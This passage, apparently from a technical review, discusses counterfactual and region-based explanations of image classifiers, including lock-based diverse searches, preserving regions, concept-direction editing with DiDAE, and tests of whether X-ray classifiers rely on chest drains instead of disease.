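The score is 0 if both counterfactuals change the factors in the same proportions and 1 if they change entirely different factors. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

| Classification task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 19.2 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 72.9 |
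| Blond hair | 46.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 | 75.5 |
| Smiling, with an added copyright mark | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 30.9 |
| The same, with a vision transformer | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 22.7 |
| Synthetic squares | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 95.5 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 18.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 33.6 |

SCE has the highest score on every task. The other methods have no lock and rely on random variation between runs, which often leads them back to the same change. But the comparison covers only successful flips, and ACE flipped only 3.4 percent of decisions on the synthetic squares, so its score there is based on very few images. For faces, a high score shows that the attribute-recognition network responds differently to the two edits, but the regions they changed may still overlap.

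Bender and colleagues also switched off parts of SCE on the synthetic squares. Replacing the lock with random variation reduced diversity from 95.5 to 7.4. Keeping the lock but removing the sparsity mechanism reduced it to 6.5. We would expect this second result if the first counterfactual changed several factors at once and left little for the next one to change. But the second test also removed RePaint, which SCE relies on for its pixel lock, so it may have weakened the lock too.

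The lock made much less difference to repairing the classifier. In the synthetic images, the correct class depends on the brightness of the square, but the classifier had learned to use the background, whose brightness usually matched the square's. Bender and colleagues retrained it using counterfactuals and a simulated user who knew the correct answers. This removed 93.4 percent of its errors with the lock and 89.9 percent without it. One counterfactual that reveals the classifier's reliance on the background may be enough for this repair, and a second matters more when a classifier has several faults.

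SCE typically produced only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. That number results from this search and its settings, so we can't infer from it how many different changes could flip the classifier's decision.

### Counting preserving regions

Researchers have counted alternatives on a larger scale for preserving regions, which are sufficient for keeping the decision, not for flipping it.

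In an early study, *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) tested VGGNet, an older image classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 49 squares and blacked out different combinations. A set of squares qualified if the classifier kept at least 90 percent of its original confidence when only those squares were visible, and if no smaller part of the set was enough. In 80 percent of the photographs, they found a qualifying set of 10 squares or fewer, about a fifth of the image. In one photograph of a goldfinch, each of three different regions was enough on its own for the classifier to identify the bird with high confidence.

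The reported averages for the widest search are 1.87 preserving regions per photograph if the regions share no squares, and 4.51 if any two may share one square. These averages are doubtful because the same results list two as the most common number without overlap, but also list 79 percent of the photographs as having only one.

Shitole and colleagues then tested whether seeing several regions helps people predict the classifier's scores. Sixty students looked at pairs of partly covered photographs and predicted which one would score higher. Those who saw a diagram of several preserving regions and their parts got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.3 for those who saw one kind of heatmap and 5.4 for those who saw another.

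Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's program, MULTEX, doesn't need a fixed grid. It places a circular window at a random point and shows the classifier only the pixels inside. If the original class isn't the top prediction, the program enlarges the window and then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the original class is the top prediction, the program trims the unneeded pixels. It finally keeps as many non-overlapping regions as it can. The table gives the results for 3,923 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 classifier, converted to percentages.

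| Separate preserving regions found | Original class on top | Also at least 90% of original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 52% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 22% | 1% |

More than nine in ten photographs had at least two separate regions that each kept the original class as the top prediction, but fewer than half did when the regions also had to keep 90 percent of the confidence. The count also depends on the search program. When Chockler and colleagues ran the method of Shitole and colleagues on the same photographs with its 90 percent threshold, it found two or more regions in only 30 percent of them. Either program can miss regions, so these counts are better read as minimums.

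If preserving regions are allowed to overlap, there can be an enormous number of them. Suppose an image consists of 49 green squares and a classifier outputs "green" if at least 24 of them are visible. Every set of 24 squares is then a minimal preserving region, so there are about 63 trillion such regions, but at most two can be chosen without overlap.

Looking for more than one region can reveal a fault that a single explanation would miss. In a photograph that ResNet50 labels "tennis racket", MULTEX found two regions that include part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third region shows only part of the player's shorts, but the classifier still labels it "tennis racket", with a confidence of 0.25. Changing the shorts might not change the label of the full photograph, though, where the racket is still in view.

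Several preserving regions can make a flip harder. If a photograph has three separate regions that each keep the class under every fill, a flip has to change all three. Several separate sufficient regions make a flip easier, because changing any one of them can be enough. In the cat photograph, a new snout alone produces "tiger", so the original paws can't guarantee "cat" under every fill. The paws could still be enough for "cat" on a black background, because blacking out the snout doesn't replace it with a tiger's.

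## What if the changed concepts share a region or fill the whole image?

In the cat photograph, a new snout and new paws each flipped the decision to "tiger", but both searches had added a tiger's colouring. The classifier may have responded to the same concept in both regions, so counting sufficient regions can overstate how many different concepts a classifier responds to.

It can also understate them. A smile, signs of age and make-up all change the pixels around a person's mouth. Suppose a search restricted to the mouth flips a classifier's decision from "young" to "old", and the new mouth has lined corners, paler lips and a fainter smile. The mouth is a sufficient region, but any one of the three changes, or two of them together, may have caused the flip. A smaller mask would hardly help, because lipstick and a smile both alter the lips.

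Lighting and texture aren't confined to one region. A mask that contains an entire lighting change covers the whole image, so it no longer restricts where the image can change. *Explaining in Style* (2021) raises the same problem for heatmaps, which can mark an area but can't clearly show that the size or colour of something in it mattered.

SCE, the lock-based search from the previous section, has this weakness too. Bender and colleagues (2026) note that its lock and its sparsity step work only when the features lie in separate places. On the synthetic squares, where the features are separate, SCE scored 84.0 for sparsity and 73.3 for diversity. For blond hair, where the classifier also used features linked to gender, it scored 29.5 and 22.8. On tissue images, where the second cue was each hospital's staining, it scored 16.3 and 0. The 2026 scores are based on only two factors per dataset,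 so they aren't comparable with those from 2025, and the hair and tissue figures each come from a single run.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A program can limit the kind of change instead of limiting which pixels may change. It turns the image into a list of numbers, alters one of them or moves the list in one fixed direction, and uses a generator to turn the result back into an image.

StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, was an early version of this. It uses StyleGAN2, a generator whose output depends on a list of style coordinates. Some of these control a single recognisable attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils. An ordinary StyleGAN2 may leave out details that matter to the classifier, so StylEx trains the generator to make copies that get the same classifier scores as the originals. Without this step, a generator trained on retinal photographs produced only healthy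 eyes.

StylEx then tries every coordinate in both directions on many images and picks the one that raises the target class's score most on average. It sets aside the images that this coordinate explains and repeats the search on the rest. For a single image, it can change each chosen coordinate separately or keep adding changes until the decision flips. In one example, three changes to a leaf labelled "sick" each had a small effect, and the decision flipped to "healthy" only with all three.

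The table gives the share of 1,000 images that flipped when StylEx could change up to ten attributes.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

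The paper calls this measure "sufficiency," but a flip after ten changes doesn't show that any one of them was sufficient. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping 94 percent of the images took 40 attributes.

The evidence that each coordinate changes only one attribute comes from human judgments. Participants watched animations of one coordinate and picked out another animation of the same coordinate with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. A second group described each animation in a few words, and all wrote "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. But their task was to name the most prominent change, so their answers would not have included a fainter change alongside the glasses.

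### Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders

Bender and colleagues (2026) add a check by computer. Their method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), starts with a general-purpose image network called the encoder, which stays frozen, meaning that its weights never change. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ of length 1, and the vector is approximately a weighted sum of them:

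$$z \approx \bar z + \sum_k c_k v_k.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average vector, and the coefficient $c_k$ measures how strongly direction $k$ is present in this image. To edit one concept, the program replaces $c_k$ with a new value $c'_k$:

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k.$$

The dictionary can come from labelled attributes, from the directions in which the vectors vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few directions from a large set. The new value $c'_k$ is the coefficient's highest or lowest value in a set of real images, which keeps that one coefficient within a normal range.

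A diffusion model then decodes $z'$ into an image. It also receives a code, computed from the factual image, that stores details $z$ does not capture, such as pose and layout. If $z$ is not edited, the decoder reproduces the factual image. The program needs no gradients, which makes it up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

DiDAE can also rank the whole dictionary by its effect on a classifier:

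1. It approximates the classifier's margin by a linear formula $P$ in the coefficients, with a penalty that gives most directions a weight of zero. The remaining directions are candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, it computes the step that would bring the approximate margin to zero, $\delta^* = -P(z)/(w \cdot v_k)$, where $w$ is the gradient of $P$. If $P(z) = -2$ and each unit of movement adds 0.5, the step is 4. It skips the edit if the coefficient's normal range doesn't allow a step that long.
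3. It decodes the edited vector and runs the real classifier on the new image.
4. It encodes the new image again and checks that $c_k$ moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes the last two steps counts as a verified flip. Step 3 is needed because the linear formula may not match the classifier's behavior, and step 4 is needed because the change may not appear in the decoded image.

### Rail tracks and water jets

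Bender and colleagues applied the ranking to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. Only four directions produced verified flips. A direction named "bin" came first, rail tracks came second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding.

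An automatic labelling program had named the directions, and the edited images show that its names were poor. "Bin" changes the body of the car, which is a legitimate cue. "Tracks" stands for a central view down a receding track, often with no car in sight, rather than for rails in general. The classifier labels such an empty track "freight car". The 40 flips therefore show that changing the scene in this way can be enough to flip the decision, but they don't show that adding rails beneath an unchanged passenger car would do so, despite what the name suggests.

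The first author then reviewed the image pairs and marked the tracks as spurious. Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited images with their original labels, to teach it that the tracks don't determine the class. Its average accuracy over four groups (freight or passenger cars, with or without tracks) rose from 96.4 to 97.2 percent. This is weak evidence that the retraining worked. Before it, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. If the average was computed from those photographs, correcting the first error would add 0.9 points and correcting the second would add 1.5, and either is more than the whole 0.8-point improvement.

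A second experiment, in which the researchers planted the cue themselves, is more convincing. They trained a classifier only on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The ranking put the water jet first, and in the edited images a jet appears or vanishes while the boat stays the same. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 percent on photographs without a jet and from 98.8 to 99.3 percent on those with one. The test was easier than a search for an unknown fault, because Bender and colleagues had chosen the training photographs using the same water-jet direction that the ranking then had to find.

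The checks also greatly reduced the number of flips. The linear formula predicted 444 flips for the water jet, but the real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the decoded images, and 92 of those passed the last check. In the other 17, the water-jet coefficient had not moved as intended, so something else in the new image must have caused the flip. A direction named "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, the second most, but only 4 verified ones.

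### Removing a concept and replacing it

DiDAE moves a coefficient to one end of its range, which usually does more than remove a concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) replace one concept with another in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. Their scene classifier labelled one photograph "driveway" with 69 percent confidence. They edited the feature map inside the network, where each cell describes one patch of the image.

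When the content for a building replaced the road, the classifier output "apartment building" with 22 percent confidence. When the content for an airplane replaced the building in the original scene, it output "runway" with 57 percent confidence.

Each edit removed one concept and added another, so the flips don't show how much either step contributed. Removing the road tests whether the classifier can keep its decision without it, while replacing the road tests whether evidence for another class can overcome what remains. Suppose the margin for "apartment building" starts at −4, removing the road adds 2, and adding the building adds 3. Removal alone leaves the margin at −2, and replacement raises it to +1. If adding the building raised the margin by 5 instead, replacement would still flip the decision and removal alone still wouldn't, but the building would now be sufficient even with the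 road in place. The engineer has to add the building without removing the road to tell these two cases apart.

Removing a concept is also hard to define. Setting a coefficient to zero removes the concept only if zero means absence. If the coefficients are centred on zero, a coefficient of zero gives the image an average amount of the concept. When Bender and colleagues set coefficients to zero for photographs of faces, the faces barely changed. Moving the coefficients at least five times as far made the images look unnatural.

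Doumanoglou and colleagues use two directions for each concept, one to detect it and one to add it. Suppose a patch is described by two numbers, the concept adds $(1, 0)$, and some unrelated content adds $(1, 1)$. A detector that ignores the unrelated content has to use $(1, -1)$, which gives 1 for the concept and 0 for the unrelated content. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the patch adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated content. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be unsuitable for editing, because adding it also changes unrelated content.

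### Did only one concept change?

Dictionary directions can overlap as well. In a sparse dictionary they aren't at right angles, so a step along one also moves the image along others. In DiDAE's linear formula, a step of length $\delta$ along $v_k$ changes the approximate margin by

$$\delta \sum_j \beta_j \,(v_j \cdot v_k),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of direction $j$. Suppose direction $k$ has a weight of 0.2, and another direction has a weight of 1 and an overlap of 0.3 with $k$. Each unit along $k$ then adds 0.5 to the margin, and 0.3 of that comes from the other direction. The ranking would credit all of it to $k$.

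Decoding can introduce further changes, and the check in step 4 won't detect them because it tests only whether one coefficient moved in the right direction. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They used a stricter rule on synthetic images that each show several three-digit numbers. The program switched off one number, encoded the result again, and kept the pair only if exactly that number's coefficient had gone to zero. They didn't apply this rule in the ranking.

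A single concept can also be spread over several directions. Bender and colleagues tried to repair a blond-hair classifier by deleting the spurious direction from the encoder's vectors and retraining. This closed 22.6 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy, while retraining on edited images closed 70.6 percent. They think the encoder stores the concept in other directions too. If so, a failed edit along one direction doesn't show that the classifier ignores the concept.

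Names can add to the confusion, because several directions may share one. Doumanoglou and colleagues named their directions by comparing each detector with hand-drawn outlines of objects, and several directions often got the same name. On average, a detector found 20 percent of the patches that showed its concept. Combining detectors with the same name raised this to 35 percent, so they covered different parts of the concept. The study also compared these directions with ones fitted to labelled examples, which match the names better. The fitted direction had significantly more influence on the classifier in only 34 percent of the combinations of concept and class. The directions that affect a classifier most may be hard for people to name.

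Concept labels inside the generator don't guarantee separate changes either. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a list of named attributes into the middle of a diffusion model. Its method, C-VCE, lets a user switch "smiling" from 0 to 1 while the other entries keep their requested values. At every step, C-VCE also computes a mask from a classifier's gradient, uses the new attribute to guide the image inside the mask, and pulls the rest towards the original.

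For smiles, C-VCE flipped 97.9 percent of decisions, compared with 99.8 percent for an earlier method, L-DVCE. It also changed the pixels about a third less, but a small pixel difference doesn't show that only the smile changed. Because the classifier in this test detects smiles, the test shows that C-VCE can draw a smile, but it doesn't show which of several cues a classifier relies on.

When Oueslati and colleagues switched a face to "male", C-VCE also removed the make-up, because the two attributes are correlated in the training photographs. When they asked for a beard on women's faces, which is rare in those photographs, C-VCE flipped only 1.3 percent of decisions, compared with 74.8 percent for L-DVCE. They regard this low rate as a strength, since L-DVCE's beards looked pasted on. But it is an obstacle for an engineer who wants to know whether a classifier responds to beards or to other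 male features, because C-VCE will rarely draw one without the other.

VOCCE, the method in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026), divides the image by object instead. It edits slots, vectors that each describe one object or part. *SlotDiffusion* (2023) had shown that a network can learn slots without labels, and that on faces they correspond to different parts of the face. VOCCE uses the classifier's gradient to change the slots and to steer its diffusion model, and a penalty keeps the slots close to values that are common in real images. The paper reports more local and realistic edits than earlier methods on synthetic scenes and faces, and participants in a user study preferred them.

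But a slot is closer to a region than to a concept. In SlotDiffusion's example, one slot stands for a red cube, so an edit to that slot could change the colour, the shape or both. Similarly, a slot for a mouth would hold both the smile and the lipstick. People's preference for subtle edits doesn't show which of the two flipped the decision.

### Combining a region with a direction

A mask limits where the image changes, and a concept direction limits how, so an engineer can learn more by using both. She edits the whole face along the smile direction, then copies only the edited mouth into the original image. Every pixel outside the copied region keeps its original value, as in the searches of Sobieski and colleagues, but the new content comes from a single direction instead of an open search. She also copies the original mouth into the edited face, and repeats both tests with other directions.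 The table gives invented margins for a face whose original margin is −1.

| Direction | Whole image edited | Only the mouth edited | Everything except the mouth edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | +1.1 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Make-up | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Lighting | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

A search restricted to the mouth would show only that changing the mouth is enough to flip the decision. The table also shows that editing the mouth along the smile direction is enough, while editing it along the make-up direction is not. Make-up flips the decision only when it changes both on the mouth and elsewhere, so a test of any one region could miss its effect. Lighting doesn't flip the decision within the range the engineer allowed.

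The mask removes side effects outside the mouth but not inside it. If smiling faces in the training photographs often wear lipstick, the smile edit may have reddened the lips. To check, the engineer can encode the hybrid again and look at both the smile and make-up coefficients. If make-up has risen by 0.4, she can make that change alone and run the classifier on the resulting image. If the decision doesn't flip, the lipstick was not enough by itself, though the smile may not have been enough without it. To test that, she would have to generate the smile again with the make-up coefficient held at its original value, which the decoder may not be able to do.

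This check also covers only concepts in the dictionary. If the smile edit whitened the teeth and the dictionary has no direction for white teeth, no coefficient will show the change. A smiling mouth between unsmiling cheeks is also an unnatural combination, like the jay with a bulbul's head.

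## What have region tests shown in medical images?

A smile and lipstick change the same pixels, but masks can separate cues that lie far enough apart. A well-known pair in chest X-rays is a pneumothorax and a chest drain. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays that show a pneumothorax therefore also show a drain, and a classifier can score well on them by responding to the drain.

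A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would fail the patients who need it most, because patients whose pneumothorax hasn't been noticed yet don't have a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gap suggests that the classifier used the drain but doesn't prove it, since doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see.

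### Four versions of one X-ray

An engineer needs four versions of the same X-ray to separate the two cues. The table shows the output for each version, depending on what the classifier responds to.

| Classifier responds to | Disease and drain | Disease only | Drain only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Healthy | Healthy |
| The drain | Pneumothorax | Healthy | Pneumothorax | Healthy |
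| Either one | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Healthy |
| Only both together | Pneumothorax | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |

Only a classifier that responds to the disease alone is right every time. One that responds to the drain alone misses untreated patients and raises false alarms for patients whose lung has recovered but who still have the drain. If either cue is enough, the classifier misses nobody but raises the same false alarms. If it needs both cues, it misses untreated patients but raises no false alarms.

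Suppose the engineer removes the disease but keeps the drain, and the classifier still outputs "pneumothorax". The drain and the rest of the image are then enough for that label. To find out whether the classifier ignores the disease or accepts either cue, she also needs to test the disease-only version. She can check the editing by testing the version with neither cue. If the classifier still outputs "pneumothorax", it is responding to something else, perhaps a trace left by the edit.

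Hospitals rarely have all four images of one patient, so researchers who use real X-rays must compare different people. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses two test sets of 100 images, each balanced over the four groups. With 25 images per group, one mistake changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Patients in different groups may also differ in age or severity of illness, a problem that editing a single patient's image avoids.

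### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used image editing to make X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Such images make up only 1 percent of CANDID-PTX, the dataset they used, and its test set had just 16.

Their editor, also called RadEdit, takes two masks. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers the drain. A text prompt, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", describes a normal X-ray. At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. Inside the edit mask, the program combines the two predictions as

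$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + 15\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}),$$

which strongly exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Elsewhere it uses only the prediction without the prompt. It then restores the original content inside the keep mask, with the amount of noise that belongs to that step.

RadEdit can slightly change pixels outside both masks so that the new lung tissue fits its surroundings. It therefore confines changes less strictly than the region-restricted search of Sobieski and colleagues. Its aim is also different, because the classifier under test doesn't guide the edit. The edit is meant to produce a healthy lung, and the engineer then checks whether it flips the classifier's decision.

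The keep mask is there because the diffusion model has learned the same correlation as the classifier. In one example, LANCE, an earlier editor that doesn't use masks, removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. DiffEdit draws its own masks, but they matched the hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax poorly and often included the drain.

Pérez-García and colleagues tested two classifiers on the edited images, a weak one trained on CANDID-PTX and a strong one trained on another dataset. The strong one was trained to detect pneumothorax and to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain, an approach taken from *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021). A second experiment used COVID-19 classifiers.

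| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, weak | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, strong | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, weak | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, strong | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The correct answer for every edited image in the pneumothorax test is "no pneumothorax", but the weak classifier still reported the disease in about 82 percent of them. The strong classifier was mostly correct on the same images, which suggests that the edits didn't leave obvious signs of disease. This comparison is the best evidence that the weak classifier is at fault rather than the editing. It isn't conclusive, because two classifiers can respond differently to the same editing error.

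The roughly 630 edited images all show a drain without the disease, so they can't reveal whether the weak classifier ignores the disease or treats either cue as sufficient. They also don't isolate the drain from other signs of treatment left in the images, such as additional tubes or the patient's position.

In the COVID-19 experiment, the weak classifier was trained on positive and negative images from different collections. The program edited only the boxes that marked signs of the disease and left everything outside them unchanged. Accuracy fell to 5.5 percent, so the surroundings were nearly always enough for the classifier to keep its decision. But the surroundings include text markers, contrast and framing, and the test doesn't show which of these the classifier used.

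### Changing the device and keeping the disease

Nina Weng, Paraskevas Pegios and colleagues made the opposite edit in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, which introduced FastDiME. They removed devices from images that had them and added them to those that didn't. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the device, guided the edits, so the classifier under test did not influence them.

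To check that the method detects reliance on a device, they created that reliance by training classifiers on sets in which 100 or 75 percent of the diseased images contained the device. They also trained classifiers on balanced sets, in which the figure was 50 percent and the device gave no information about the disease. The table shows the average change in each classifier's confidence that the disease was present.

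| Disease and device | Diseased training images with device | Device removed | Device added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
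| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The average effects nearly vanish when the training data are balanced, as they should, but an average near zero can hide changes in individual images. For the pacemaker, the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was still 0.12 with balanced training, compared with 0.36 at full correlation. Part of the effect in any single image may therefore come from the editing.

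Adding a drain had a much larger effect than removing one. Overdetermination may partly explain this, since a visible pneumothorax can keep the confidence high after the drain is removed. The drain may also have been hard to erase. The edits changed the device-recognising classifier's confidence by only 0.22 on average for drains, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. An engineer who saw only the −0.04 might wrongly conclude that the pneumothorax classifier barely used the drain.

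### Later editors

Newer programs rely less on hand-drawn masks. *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes either the devices or the disease from an X-ray in response to a text prompt. Its opening example shows a patient with fluid around the lung. An older, classifier-guided method produced a counterfactual that the classifier classified as healthy, although the diseased area had not changed. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the classifier associating the disease with a medical device. The image is useless as a picture of a healthy chest, but it reveals a fault in the classifier that a perfect edit of the disease might not have revealed.

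*RoentMod* (2025) extends the approach from devices to other diseases. It adds a finding to a real X-ray to test whether a classifier treats one disease as a sign of another.

In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) ran RadEdit on 2,400 requests to edit chest radiographs. It made an unintended change in 7.0 percent of cases. In 82.7 percent, it made the requested change, left other findings alone and produced an image of adequate quality. Two readers who didn't know which program had made each image judged 82.1 percent of a smaller sample valid.

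Afaq and Raza's own editor reached 93.5 percent and kept the devices in 476 of the 480 images that had them. It copies the original pixels back outside its final mask, so it is better suited to a strict region test. They measured only the quality of the edits, not what any diagnostic classifier relied on.

These figures help interpret the earlier pneumothorax results, although the images and requests were different. If about 17 percent of RadEdit's edits are faulty, that could explain the strong classifier's 12-point drop in accuracy, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to a mild remaining dependence on the drain, but not the weak classifier's 75-point drop.

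Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, edit without masks when changing features of the whole X-ray, such as the direction from which it was taken. After they changed the view, a separate network detected the new view in 99.6 percent of the images, but a check for fluid around the lung matched the original label in only 72.6 percent. Some of the disagreement may be the checking network's own error. The rest would mean that the edit had altered the disease too.

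### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid generative models altogether. They start with a scan that the classifier calls healthy and borrow pixel values from scans that it calls diseased. Beforehand, they run ReX, the program that finds small preserving regions, on every diseased scan in a reference set. The search then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased scan closest to the healthy one, measured by the straight-line distance between their pixels.
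2. Collect the pixel values in that scan's explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
3. Place a small rectangular mask on the healthy scan, at the position where the explanation was centred in the diseased scan.
4. Move each pixel under the mask a step towards the nearest collected value and run the classifier.
5. If the decision hasn't flipped, take a larger step. When the image reaches a set distance from the original, start again with a larger mask.
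6. After a flip, smooth the outline of the patch. If no mask works, return nothing.

Sorting the values discards their arrangement, so the patch takes on the brightness of a tumour but not its shape or texture. A flip therefore shows that those brightness values at that place can be enough to change the classifier's decision. A clinician can test a particular structure by choosing the patch's position, but the experiments took the position from another patient's scan and let the mask grow, so they don't show which structures matter.

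Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The classifiers had classified all of them as negative, sometimes wrongly. For example, one classifier missed a tumour in a scan, and the method shows a small change to the image that would have made the output "tumour".

They counted a success only if the decision flipped and the new image stayed within a set perceptual distance of the original. Their better version took its pixel values from what Kelly and Chockler call complete explanations. It succeeded on 85 percent of the brain images with a distance limit of 0.25, and on 67 percent of the skin images with a limit of 0.48.

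The comparison included a GAN, an older type of image generator, and a diffusion model. The GAN flipped the classifier's decision on most of the brain images, but it changed them so much that every result differed from its original in pixel values by more than the limit. Kelly and colleagues had set that limit so that 99 percent of pairs of different scans fell within it. The GAN's results also resembled one another more than the original scans did, which suggests that it made nearly the same change each time. The diffusion model also flipped decisions, but it made larger changes than the new method did.

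On the skin images, the order reversed when the distance limit was loose, with both generators succeeding more often than Kelly and colleagues' method. So did a simple method that pasted a complete explanation straight into the photograph. Kelly and colleagues' method is therefore better at making small changes, and its search has a distance limit built in. A fairer test of the generators would use hybrids that take only one region from their output.

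### Does an audit need realistic images?

Kelly and colleagues argue that clinical plausibility matters for simulating a disease but not for auditing a classifier. If a meaningless grey patch flips a classifier's decision from "healthy" to "tumour", it has exposed the kind of fault an audit is meant to find. They add that a generator introduces its own bias.

RadEdit's need for a keep mask supports Kelly and colleagues' point about bias, because a generator that always removes the drain with the pneumothorax can't produce an image with only the drain. Their method uses no generator, but the counterfactual it finds still depends on the reference scans, the rectangular masks, the distance limit and the smoothing.

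Some edits that appear biased also show what the classifier responds to. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) describes adding a pale patch to the upper lung, where fluid around the lung would not be expected. When a classifier then guided an edit towards "fluid", the program often made the patch stronger. This edit depicts the disease poorly, but the patch could raise the score only because the classifier responded to it.

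The argument for realistic test images is that a classifier in a hospital will never receive most artificial ones, so its response to a grey rectangle may reveal little about its mistakes on patients. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner and used a generator to make test images look as if they came from another. They then compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real X-rays from the other scanner.

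The correlation was 0.93 for the realistic edits and 0.30 for the best simple alteration, which sharpened the images. But this result combines two makes of scanner. Performance fell on one and rose on the other, so an edit that only got the direction right would produce a high correlation. A rank-based measure was lower, at 0.49 for the realistic edits and 0.13 for sharpening. The study also changed whole images, so it supports realistic region edits only by analogy.

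The two sides disagree about which fills are admissible, as defined earlier. Kelly and colleagues accept any pixel values their search can reach within the distance limit, while their opponents accept only images that a scanner could produce from a real patient. So both can be right when they disagree about whether a region is sufficient.

A hospital that wants to know how a classifier will perform on patients with chest drains needs realistic drain-only images, because it will treat such patients. An engineer who wants to know why the classifier missed one tumour can learn from pixel values that no scanner would produce, since she is asking what changes the classifier's output, but she can't use the result to estimate how many patients it will misdiagnose. A clinician who wants to see what the disease would look like in a particular patient needs an image that is medically correct as well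 as realistic. A flip in the classifier's decision doesn't establish that the image is both.

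## Does a successful flip show that the region matters?

Suppose a search that changes only a jay's head produces a realistic image that the classifier labels "bulbul". Every pixel outside the head is unchanged, so the new head caused the flip. The head is therefore a sufficient region, but this result covers only one fill, one photograph and one classifier.

Sobieski and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from such results. They write that a person can "state with certainty" which change the new prediction depends on, and that restricted edits allow causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning. The first claim is right if "change" means the whole new head and not one concept within it. The second needs more evidence. An engineer usually wants to know whether the classifier relies on the head to tell jays from bulbuls in ordinary photographs. A flip is evidence that it does only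 if a search in some other region was less likely to succeed.

A successful flip may not show that the region matters, because a region is sufficient if just one fill flips the decision, and the program has a huge number of fills to choose from. A region covering a tenth of a 256 by 256 pixel image contains about 6,550 pixels, or almost 20,000 colour values. With that many values to change, a search might succeed almost anywhere in the image.

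### How often do random regions work?

Sobieski and colleagues ran the comparison this question requires, though their aim was to test whether RCSB, their search program, could handle regions drawn by hand. To simulate such regions, they paired the photographs from their main benchmark with random masks, which take no account of the classifier or the photograph's content. In a separate test, they let RCSB change the whole animal, using outlines from a segmentation program.

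The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped. The attribution regions contain the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest.

| Region | Share of the image | Zebra–sorrel | Cheetah–cougar | Egyptian–Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 20% | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
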